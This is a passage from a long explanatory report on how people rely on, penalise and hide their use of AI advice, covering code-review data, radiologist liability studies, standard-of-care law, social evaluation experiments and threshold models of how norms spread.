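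People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as output grew. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer had about twice as many as before. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

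This could happen without anyone at the company ordering reviewers to trust AI. Reviewers had more to check in about the same amount of time, and approving a change was the quickest way to deal with it. The figures are good evidence that people checked less, but not that they let through worse code, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading and the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise.

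### Blame for missing what an AI found

Doctors risk more than a poor review, because a patient may sue them for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors might react. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The cases differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

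Half of the participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had flagged it, according to figures from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. For the cancer, the share rose from 63.5% to 78.7%. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something an AI correctly finds "could be worse" for radiologists than missing it without AI.

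Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. The share who blamed the radiologist for ignoring the AI's alarm about the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% among those told that half of its alarms were false. A careful radiologist might well dismiss an alarm from such a system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had missed the bleed, the share who held the radiologist liable fell from half to a third among those told how often it wrongly gave the all-clear.

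The patient was ill in every case, so an AI that raised the alarm was always right. The experiment therefore can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery. It also didn't test a case in which a human colleague spotted the problem. Jurors might blame a radiologist just as much for overlooking a colleague's warning, in which case the AI would have no special authority.

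A 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team suggests that jurors may be punishing apparent carelessness more than disagreement with AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes how the researchers gave nearly 300 mock jurors a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed after rejecting an AI's finding of it. Nearly three-quarters thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty, but only 53% thought so of one who read it twice, though both had rejected the AI's finding. Jurors may therefore want doctors to take an AI's finding seriously without requiring them to accept it.

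Lawyers had earlier worried about the opposite problem. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* presents the argument that doctors are safest when they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, since following normal practice protects them from liability. On that view, a doctor takes a legal risk by accepting an AI's unusual recommendation, even a good one. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) put the question to potential jurors in an online study and concluded that liability law is unlikely to undermine the use of such tools and may even encourage it.

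Liability could also make doctors reluctant to consult AI, because once it has flagged something, they have to act on the finding or be able to defend ignoring it. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a doctor who decides whether to use AI, knowing that it will reduce uncertainty but may also change who is liable if the patient comes to harm. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), the model suggested that doctors would consult AI least when they are most unsure what to do. Blame for ignoring AI would therefore push doctors towards deference mainly where they can't avoid consulting it.

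### How common practice can become a legal duty

A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is the level of care that a reasonably competent doctor would provide. Courts judge this partly by what other doctors do. Common practice can become a duty, because a doctor who departs from it may have to explain why.

Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who works without AI is therefore protected while a responsible group of doctors does the same for logical reasons, but she loses that protection if nearly all of them adopt it.

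In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) sets out how English doctors could acquire a duty to use AI. First, a regulator has to approve the tool, and then a body that issues clinical guidance, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has to endorse it. Doctors must also have enough information about what the tool is for, what data it was trained on and where it fails. Once these conditions are met, Berz argues, courts should expect a doctor to use the tool or explain why she didn't. She might say that it was unavailable, that the patient had refused or that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

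The duty to follow the tool's advice would be weaker. Berz argues that a doctor may reject a recommendation if she can give a clinical reason, and that she should have to answer for rejecting it only if she could understand why the tool made it. As more doctors rely on a tool, custom could replace official endorsement, and a doctor who departed from its advice would have to justify it by citing the patient's circumstances or the tool's known limits. Doctors would still formally be free to use their own judgment, but a busy doctor who must give reasons only when she disagrees will sometimes find it easier to agree.

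Others expect accuracy alone to create the duty. Berz quotes a 2019 article by Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted that malpractice law would require doctors to use machines once they were demonstrably better at diagnosis. Berz replies that an AI that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, and that good average results can hide worse ones for patients who are rare in its training data. This is a strong argument against making doctors obey an AI, but it is less persuasive against making them look at its answer, since a doctor who is better than the AI can still overrule it.

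Berz's framework is a proposal, and English courts may not adopt it. In the US, the law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that AI will very likely change the standard of care, but gradually and "in certain subspecialties". One factor will be how many other doctors use a tool. In another interview that October, he said courts were still grappling with the first negligence cases about AI and expected rulings to differ from state to state. A general duty to consult AI is therefore unlikely to have emerged by late 2026, although a court or professional body could have created one for a particular tool.

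Doctors may face blame whichever way they decide. In a university press release quoted by Medical Economics, the management researcher Shefali Patil said that AI is "shifting liability onto physicians", who must interpret systems that even the developers can't fully explain. A doctor who defers to a mistaken AI is still responsible for the result.

### Professionals who ignore AI

Many people still avoid AI at work. In Gallup's August 2026 figures, 49% of employees said that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 32% of all employees used it at least a few times a week. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Most of you are rejecting AI*).

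Some workers who avoid AI doubt its judgment. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) said that AI made up information when she used it for legal research, even when the tools were built for lawyers. Others worry about their jobs. Among workers who admitted to sabotaging their company's AI, 30% said they feared it would replace them. Some non-users may also lack access. Autodesk, a software company, at first blocked some AI coding tools, though employees used them in secret.

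Low use doesn't show how professionals respond to advice once they have it. Berz cites research that found algorithm aversion, particularly when the decision was uncertain or morally difficult. But when an algorithm only supported the decision, the same research found that people tended to rely on it too much and became less careful about catching its mistakes. Most employers' orders put AI in that supporting role, so an employee who would never agree to let AI decide could still follow it most of the time.

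## What does it cost to be seen relying on AI?

People often see someone who uses AI as lazier, less competent or less trustworthy, even when the work is just as good. Researchers call this a social evaluation penalty. In response, people seem to hide their AI use more often than they give it up, although in one field experiment workers followed an AI's advice less when an evaluator could see them doing it. People who use AI a lot usually judge other users less harshly, and sometimes not harshly at all. Most of this evidence is about the workplace, where some employers also penalise staff for not using AI.

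### What colleagues think of AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first study, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used. These answers are direct evidence of an injunctive norm against using AI.

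The second experiment suggests these fears are realistic. In it, 1,215 people rated an employee who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the employee who used AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the others, so they weren't just marking down anyone who needed help. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

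In the third, 1,718 people played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their pay depended on how well the candidate they chose performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't either, while managers who often used it were more likely to choose the daily user.

The last experiment, with 1,006 people, varied the job. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see AI users as lazy and therefore as a worse fit, especially for manual tasks such as writing notes by hand. When the job was to send personalised emails, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited.

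Participants knew almost nothing else about the people they were judging. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for an employee with a long-standing reputation for hard work. Ruth's colleagues have watched her work for years, so learning that she had consulted a chatbot might hardly change their opinion of her.

Engineers imposed a similar penalty when they could inspect the work itself. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only whether its author had supposedly used AI. The engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

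Part of that 9% could reflect a sensible inference. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by the Duke team of Reif, Larrick and Soll, points out that AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, so good results reveal less about the person who produced them. That reasoning doesn't explain why the penalty should be larger for women.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, first had people count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of up to £1. Some of them could press a button to see a language model's answer. A second group of 491 people in the UK then received 40p each, which they could keep or spend on reducing the bonuses of people who had got all five answers right. Each penny they spent cut someone else's bonus by five pence and gained them nothing.

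On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for all five pictures, compared with about 10% for someone who had no access to it. The more often a person had used the model, the more of that person's bonus participants destroyed. A minority accounted for much of the destruction, since at least half of the participants destroyed no more than a fifth of the heaviest users' bonus.

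The people they punished had broken no rule, because the researchers had offered them the button. But the experiment didn't include any other shortcut, such as ordinary counting software, so participants may have resented the easy money more than the use of AI. Counting emojis also has little point apart from the effort it takes.

Outside the laboratory, people seen relying on AI could face milder penalties. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers gave less help to employees who worked with AI.

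### An experiment with real jobs

The studies so far mostly show how people judge AI users. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether the fear of being judged changes what workers do. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Workers chose a category for each image, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

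Each worker earned $10 and had a chance to repeat the job for double the pay. Almog told them he would invite 30% of them back, guided by a human resources specialist's scores. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same kind of AI help. A worker who believed this had no reason to turn down good advice.

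| | AI reliance hidden | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible followed the AI about 14% less often, and their final accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but this didn't make those answers more accurate. The small difference in first-answer accuracy could easily be due to chance.

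Workers whose reliance was visible also didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the other group's switches at random, that group's gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

Most workers would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have given them a score of about 85%, well above the average in either group. Ruth doesn't have a success rate like this to go by.

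To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose whether a sentence in the public feedback on their Upwork profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback wouldn't mention AI use, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% when workers believed it would also show whether they had relied on AI more or less than average. Almog concludes that they feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgment.

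The instructions may have exaggerated this shift by reminding workers in the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers. Effort remained the most popular choice in both groups. But when 283 workers later rated how important it was to show employers each trait, confidence in their judgment ranked last for work in general and first for work with AI.

Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork. They followed the AI no more often than the others, and many said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations of them.

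The workers also penalised reliance in each other. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score 20 others based on their accuracy and how often they had switched, and paid them more if the worker they were matched with did well in the second job. The scorers took off about as many points for three extra switches as for one wrong answer. A penalty could be fair, because if two workers have the same final score, the one who switched less probably recognised more images unaided. But both would have the AI's help again in the second job, so that skill should have mattered much less than in a job without AI.

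Almog's experiment comes closer to measuring deference than the others, because the AI gave an answer without reasons and workers decided whether to adopt it. Some switches to the AI's answer weren't deference, since a worker might look at the image again and see that it was a bear. All the workers had to look at the AI's recommendation, so nobody could look bad for consulting it, but they avoided being seen to accept it. Staff may therefore feel they must appear to decide for themselves even when their employer expects them to consult AI.

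Workers might have been just as reluctant to let an evaluator see them copying a human colleague. Almog didn't test this, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

### Love letters and timetables

In personal life, how harshly people judge AI use depends heavily on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 people in the UK. Participants thought worse of people who used AI for many tasks, especially writing love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They were much less critical of people who used it to write computer code or plan a schedule.

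The researchers' explanation is that effort means something different in a relationship. A timetable is just as useful whoever wrote it, but people value an apology partly because it shows that the sender has thought about what they did. When AI writes it, the recipient may suspect that the sender doesn't care much. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the person finished the message themselves, had a good reason for using AI and was honest about it.

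These results are about having a chatbot write a message, so they don't apply directly to asking one for advice. If Ruth asks a chatbot how to tell her husband that she wants to refuse the job, she may be taking more trouble over the conversation, and he could be touched or offended. If she tells him that she has refused because the chatbot said so, he has more reason to feel that she gave the family too little thought. The Americans surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues likewise objected far more to citing AI as the reason for a breakup than to using it to help resolve a conflict.

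Even a leader who only consults AI can attract criticism. In August 2025, critics objected when Sweden's prime minister sought second opinions from AI. People criticize prime ministers for much of what they do, so the case reveals little about how they would react to a friend who did the same.

### Honesty costs trust, and exposure costs more

People who admit to using AI also lose others' trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this consistently in *The Transparency Dilemma*, on tasks from communication and analysis to art. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

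Schilke and Reimann report that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when they had used AI only for proofreading. Trust in them fell further when a third party exposed their use than when they disclosed it themselves.

Whether someone is better off hiding AI use depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose Ruth would lose two points of trust with her manager if she admitted using AI, and three if she hid it and was found out. If she cared only about trust, she would do better to keep quiet unless she thought the chance of being found out was above two in three. In private decisions about jobs or relationships, that chance is usually low, because nobody else sees the chat.

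Claiming not to have used AI can also backfire. In the experiment by Niszczota and Grützner, people destroyed 11.5% of a person's bonus when that person reported never pressing the AI button, compared with 9.7% when they could see that the person hadn't pressed it. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people doubt such claims once AI is available.

Doctors face a similar problem with patients. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Compared with doctors who said they never used AI, those who said they did seemed less warm and less competent, and participants were less willing to book an appointment with them. A doctor could therefore lose patients by advertising that she uses AI, and later be blamed in court for overruling it.

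### Hidden use and under-reporting

Many people respond by hiding their AI use. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, a 2026 study of 19 computing students, participants overwhelmingly said they hid it from classmates and instructors. One student switched browser tabs when a professor was nearby. Eight said they were comfortable mentioning it to some people, such as close friends or those who already used AI openly.

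*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes knowledge workers who worried about telling colleagues they used AI, even when they could see that many others used it too. When people keep quiet about using AI, colleagues have fewer chances to learn from one another or agree on which uses are acceptable.

Everyday uses can be embarrassing too. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools." Others were happy to mention AI if they could explain how little it had done, because they feared a simple "made with AI" label would deny them credit for their own work.

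If people also hide their AI use from researchers, surveys will undercount it. Ling, Kale and Imas tested this with 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. The researchers think most of the gap comes from students who use AI but won't admit it, even in an anonymous survey.

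In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas puts the true figure close to 90% and mentions seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops during his classes. The researchers also asked a second group of students, 98 according to The Hechinger Report, to explain the gap. Many pointed to shame or the fear of seeming unable to do the work, but they were guessing at other people's motives, so their answers can't establish what caused it.

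The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap between 60% and 90%. According to The Hechinger Report, students said whether they believed "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students use it, then the average student does, and everyone could truthfully have said yes. The students' answers about frequency avoid this problem. The largest group said they used AI on no more than one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

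At least one of those answers is wrong, but students could be overestimating their friends' use rather than hiding their own. The Hechinger Report compares this to heavy drinking, which students often believe is more common than it is. The true share of users is probably between 60% and 90%. Imas's estimate is plausible but hard to confirm without records of what students did.

Imas expects people to exaggerate their AI use in workplaces that encourage it. This fits the Howdy survey, in which some professionals admitted pretending to use AI. Polls may therefore overstate use in those workplaces and understate it where using AI is embarrassing.

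### Does the penalty reduce use or hide it?

It probably does both, depending on how easily others can see the AI use. Almog's workers couldn't hide how often they switched to the AI's answer, and they followed it less. The effect was modest, since they still accepted its answer more than half the time when it disagreed with them. Almog also reports a companion study in which being observed reduced people's use of AI advice even when they had no money at stake.

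Most people who ask a chatbot for advice can avoid mentioning it. In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, participants who imagined using AI said they would be less likely to disclose it. Stigma seems to keep few people from using chatbots. Hardly any non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of being judged as a major reason, though some may not want to admit it.

If the penalty for relying on AI mostly leads people to hide their use, it does little to protect their own judgment. Ruth could follow a chatbot's recommendation without weighing it and tell her friends that she had thought it over for weeks. They would admire her independence, but hiding the chatbot's role would not have made her defer to it any less.

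The penalty could lead to worse decisions. Someone who hides a chatbot's advice can't easily ask a friend to check it. A worker who rejects good advice to look confident, as some of Almog's workers seem to have done, isn't using better judgment.

### Is the penalty fading?

The best evidence from 2026 that the penalty can disappear comes from Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's software engineers review four pieces of code each. Labels described each author as junior or senior and said whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, though the study was large enough to detect a penalty as big as the one in the earlier experiment with engineers. A junior label did lower the ratings, so information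 about the author did influence the reviewers.

Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues compare them with engineers at a large Chinese technology company, apparently the ones studied in the experiment by Acar and colleagues. Only 41% of the engineers there had adopted AI, and the penalty came entirely from those who hadn't.

Other studies also find that people who use AI are more lenient toward others who use it. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that frequent AI users imposed no penalty in the Duke experiments, and it advises managers to use AI openly. In the emoji experiment, regular users of language models increased their punishment less than other participants did as the other person's use rose.

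This pattern doesn't prove that using AI makes people more tolerant, because people who never objected to AI may have been the first to adopt it. The Microsoft result is some evidence against that explanation, since almost everyone there uses AI, probably including some who once disliked it. But Microsoft sells AI tools and has pressed some of its staff to use them, so its engineers may be unusually keen on AI or reluctant to criticise a colleague for using it.

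Some reviewers may also have missed the label, which was part of a short message describing the code. At least some noticed it, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 comments on the other code.

Other findings suggest that familiarity won't remove the penalty everywhere. Schilke and Reimann found that people with a favourable view of technology still penalised disclosure, though less heavily. Younger participants in the study of family doctors reacted more strongly against AI, although young adults use chatbots the most. Almog's evaluators had all just used AI in the same job and still marked others down for relying on it.

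The Microsoft and Upwork results may differ because Butler's label showed only that an author had used AI, while Almog's profiles showed how often a worker had given up their own answer for the AI's. Deferring to AI could remain embarrassing even if using it becomes respectable.

A clear test of whether the stigma of being seen relying on AI is fading would repeat the same experiment with the same kind of people over several years. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) repeated a survey at a university and found that familiarity with AI rose among students and staff between 2024 and 2026. But more familiarity doesn't necessarily mean less stigma, since the computing students who hide their screens are probably as familiar with AI as anyone on campus.

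Imas predicted in August 2025 that shame about using AI would be "short-lived to medium-lived" in education. He compared AI to the calculator, which students now use without embarrassment because courses make clear when it is allowed. His prediction seems plausible for coursework and for jobs with clear rules about AI. Friends and couples rarely set such rules, so the stigma may last longer when people ask AI about their relationships.

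## How could a private habit become a social expectation?

A habit can become an expectation when enough people follow it openly that others copy them, want their approval or fear blame for doing otherwise. Experiments support parts of this account for AI and other algorithms. People are more willing to use an algorithm when they learn that others use it, and they judge its mistakes less harshly when using it is customary. But no experiment seems to have found a tipping point for AI advice, and one estimate of a tipping point, 25%, comes from a game about naming faces. Because people can consult a chatbot in secret, asking AI could become almost universal without anyone expecting others to do it.

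### Three reasons to copy others

If several of Ruth's colleagues asked a chatbot before they changed jobs, she may conclude that asking is worthwhile and do the same, even if they would never know whether she had. Kornowicz and colleagues note that people look to others most when they are unsure how to behave, so their experiment on AI and regret was about a new employee.

Ruth may also want her colleagues' approval, which depends on whether they can see what she does and what they think of it. She has a reason to mention the chatbot if they admire people who use AI, and to keep quiet if they think using it is for lazy people.

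Finally, she may want to avoid blame or regret. If she takes the job and hates it, her husband could ask why she didn't do what everyone else does first. Even if he didn't, she could ask herself. Kornowicz and colleagues explain that people find it easier to imagine a better outcome when they have done something unusual, which makes a bad result feel worse. They cite a 1986 finding that juries award more compensation for harm in unusual circumstances.

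Learning can make a practice common, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to criticise people who decide without AI. The wish for approval and the fear of blame do more to turn a common practice into a social norm.

### How one person can stop the spread

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of the group that must act before that person thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks.

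Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window whatever the others do. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person has started, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. After the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting.

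If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after one person breaks a window, because nobody is willing to join a single rioter. This crowd is almost identical to the first, but it produces one rioter instead of 100.

The same could happen in an office where 100 people are deciding whether to consult AI openly. Only one might do so, even though the other 99 would be willing to join in once a few colleagues had started. Or all 100 might, although many were willing only after seeing dozens of others do it. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", so widespread use of AI doesn't show that most people favour it.

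The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of people have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less takes part in the next period. The spread stops when F(r), the share of people with thresholds of r or less, equals r, the share who have joined, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

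Average willingness doesn't reliably predict how many people will join in. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When most thresholds were close to the average, only about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, because enough people had low thresholds to start the riot. Two companies with the same average attitude to AI could therefore end up with very different practices.

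Friends can also make a practice look more common than it is. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd where 48 out of 100 people have joined. She would stay out if she gave everyone equal weight. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of whom have joined, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, she reacts as if 63 out of 120 people, or 52.5%, had joined, so she joins too. Ruth could likewise feel that "everyone" asks a chatbot because most of her friends do.

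A single missing person may matter less than the riot example suggests. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) points out that Granovetter didn't test his model on real behaviour and that he assumed people always act exactly on their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 in which people occasionally joined too early or failed to join when their threshold was reached. Without these errors, the behaviour spread to nearly everyone in only a quarter of groups. When people made these errors, it eventually spread to everyone, because someone who joined too early could take the place of a missing person. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. If AI use works similarly, one missing enthusiast is less likely to stop it from spreading in a large company than in a small team.

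### A committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a small group can overturn an established practice. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, participants were paired and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They then switched partners, and never saw what the whole group was doing.

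Each group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a different one. In five groups, these people made up less than 25% of the group, and on average 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants in each group switched. In one comparison, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

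The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that tipping points exist, but it doesn't show that one in four people could make asking AI an expectation. They say that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, people with longer memories need to meet more dissenters before they switch, though the required minority stays well below half. They also acknowledge that people outside the laboratory may be emotionally attached to the old practice.

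The biggest difference between the game and AI use is what people gain by agreeing. In the game, a name for a face is worth nothing unless one's partner chooses it too, whereas a chatbot can help Ruth even if nobody else uses one. Her colleagues also lose no money when she decides without it. Ruth could hide a chat, but participants in the game couldn't hide their choice from their partner.

### A model of open and hidden use

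The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a person consults AI openly if:

b − k − s(1 − p) + e·p > 0

Here b is the benefit of the advice, k is the effort of asking, s is the stigma of being seen to ask, e is the social reward for conforming, and p is the share of people seen to consult AI. As p rises, the stigma shrinks and the reward grows.

Let b − k = 1, s = 3 and e = 2. The condition becomes 5p − 2 > 0, so the tipping point is p = 0.4. If fewer than 40% of people are seen to consult AI, each of them would do better to stop, and open use falls to zero. If more than 40% are seen to consult it, everyone else would gain by joining them, and open use spreads to everyone. The same group can therefore end up with either result. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling's main finding about such models was that they can have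 more than one stable outcome.

When people can also consult AI secretly, s and e drop out for those who do, because nobody can penalise or reward what they can't see. A secret user always gets b − k, which is 1.

| Share seen to consult AI (p) | Value of consulting openly | Value of consulting secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
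| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Everyone would consult AI secretly even if nobody did so openly, so private use could be nearly universal while open use stayed rare. Secrecy also makes it harder for open use to spread. Someone who can hide her use will reveal it only when p is above 0.6, whereas the threshold would be 0.4 if she couldn't hide it.

The model also shows when people would consult AI only because others expect it. If the advice isn't worth the effort to someone, so that b − k = −1, she would never ask in private. But if she had to choose between asking openly and not asking, she would ask once p was above 0.8. She would do even better by pretending to use AI, as some American professionals say they do, because she would get the social reward without the effort.

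An employer could use a temporary reward to raise open use of AI past the tipping point. Suppose people can't hide their use and a company adds 2.5 to the value of asking AI openly. Even the first person to ask then gains 0.5, so everyone asks. If the company later withdraws the reward, asking is still worth 3 to each person because everyone else asks. On these assumptions, an order to use AI could have a lasting effect even if enforced for only a few months.

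People with different attitudes have different thresholds, so a modest change in how a few people feel about AI could change what everybody does. Suppose 30% of an office's staff feel no stigma and always consult AI openly. Everyone else has s = 3 and therefore a threshold of 40%, so open use stops at 30%. But if s is only 2 for another 15% of staff, their threshold is 25% and they start consulting AI openly too. Open use then reaches 45%, which is above the remaining staff's threshold, so they follow.

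These results depend on simple assumptions, such as stigma falling steadily as open use rises. The model also covers only consulting AI, and Almog's experiment with freelancers suggests that deferring to it may carry a separate stigma. People could end up asking a chatbot openly but hiding how often they follow its advice.

### Does other people's use make a difference?

People seem to copy others' use of algorithms. In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved timed mazes and could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Telling them that others had used it increased its use more than telling them how accurate it was.

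Participants who used the algorithm after hearing about other users were more engaged and performed better, while those who adopted it without any information did worse. Alexander and colleagues suggest that people perform better when they have a reason to monitor the algorithm. Someone can therefore start using AI because others do and still think about its advice.

Judek (2023), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, tested whether people's choice to use an algorithm depends on how many others they hear have used it. He asked 254 people to forecast a share price ten times and paid them for accuracy. Before starting, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. All knew how accurate the algorithm had been. Half heard that few people in an earlier survey had chosen it (36%), and the other half heard that most had (71%). Both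 figures were true, because Judek had split the survey's 29 participants into two groups.

Among participants who heard that most others had chosen the algorithm, 65% chose it too, compared with 52% of those who heard that few had. Choosing it comes close to deference, because participants agreed to let the algorithm's forecasts replace their own before seeing what the algorithm predicted. It was also a good choice, because the algorithm's forecasts were wrong by 9% on average, compared with 19% for people who relied on themselves. But every participant heard something about what others had chosen, so the experiment can't show whether hearing that most had chosen the algorithm attracted people to it or hearing that few had put them off.

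Judek's results don't look like a tipping point, which requires that the share of people who join a practice at some point rises faster than the share they see already doing it. In Granovetter's terms, F(0.36) is about 0.52 and F(0.71) is about 0.65. If each new group heard how many people in the previous group had chosen the algorithm, use would therefore rise from 36% to about 52%, or fall from 71% to about 65%. If the response is a straight line between those points, use would settle at about 62% from either start.

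Judek tested only two levels, so a sharp jump could lie between them. His participants also had little reason to seek approval, since they were strangers online and the choice affected only their own pay. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about learning from others. It suggests that such learning alone can spread AI use gradually, and that a sudden change may also require social pressure.

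### Regret and blame

*Algorithm Aversion and the Aversion to Counter-normative Decision Procedures* (Bogard and Shu, 2022) introduced the idea that people avoid AI partly because using it is unusual. According to Kornowicz and colleagues, who built on that work, Bogard and Shu studied medical decisions and sports tasks with money at stake. They found that breaking with custom affected regret more than using an algorithm did, and that people even preferred the algorithm when using it was customary.

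Kornowicz and colleagues found a weaker effect in their story about a consultant whose report, written with help from an AI tool or a senior analyst, disappointed a client. When asking the analyst was usual, participants reported 1.14 points more regret on a five-point scale if the consultant had used AI than if they had asked the analyst. When using AI was usual, participants still reported more regret over AI, but the difference fell to 0.62 points.

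The two studies may have reached different results because bad medical decisions and lost money matter more than a disappointing report. The studies also measured regret differently. Kornowicz and colleagues used a five-question scale, while Bogard and Shu sometimes asked a single question.

Whether the boss or colleagues had set the example made no clear difference. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that their story may not have made the boss's higher status obvious enough. The story also mentioned no reward or punishment, so the result is weak evidence about bosses who review employees' use of AI.

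Participants' explanations suggest one reason people may still prefer human advice. When the consultant had asked the analyst even though others used AI, participants often blamed the analyst. They found it harder to blame software. If Ruth asks her former colleague and the advice turns out badly, she can share the responsibility with him more easily than with a chatbot.

These results show how people feel after a bad outcome in an imagined situation. Regret can spread a practice only if people expect to feel it and change their decision because of it. Participants in this experiment didn't choose between the analyst and the AI, so the experiment can't show that expected regret would change their choice.

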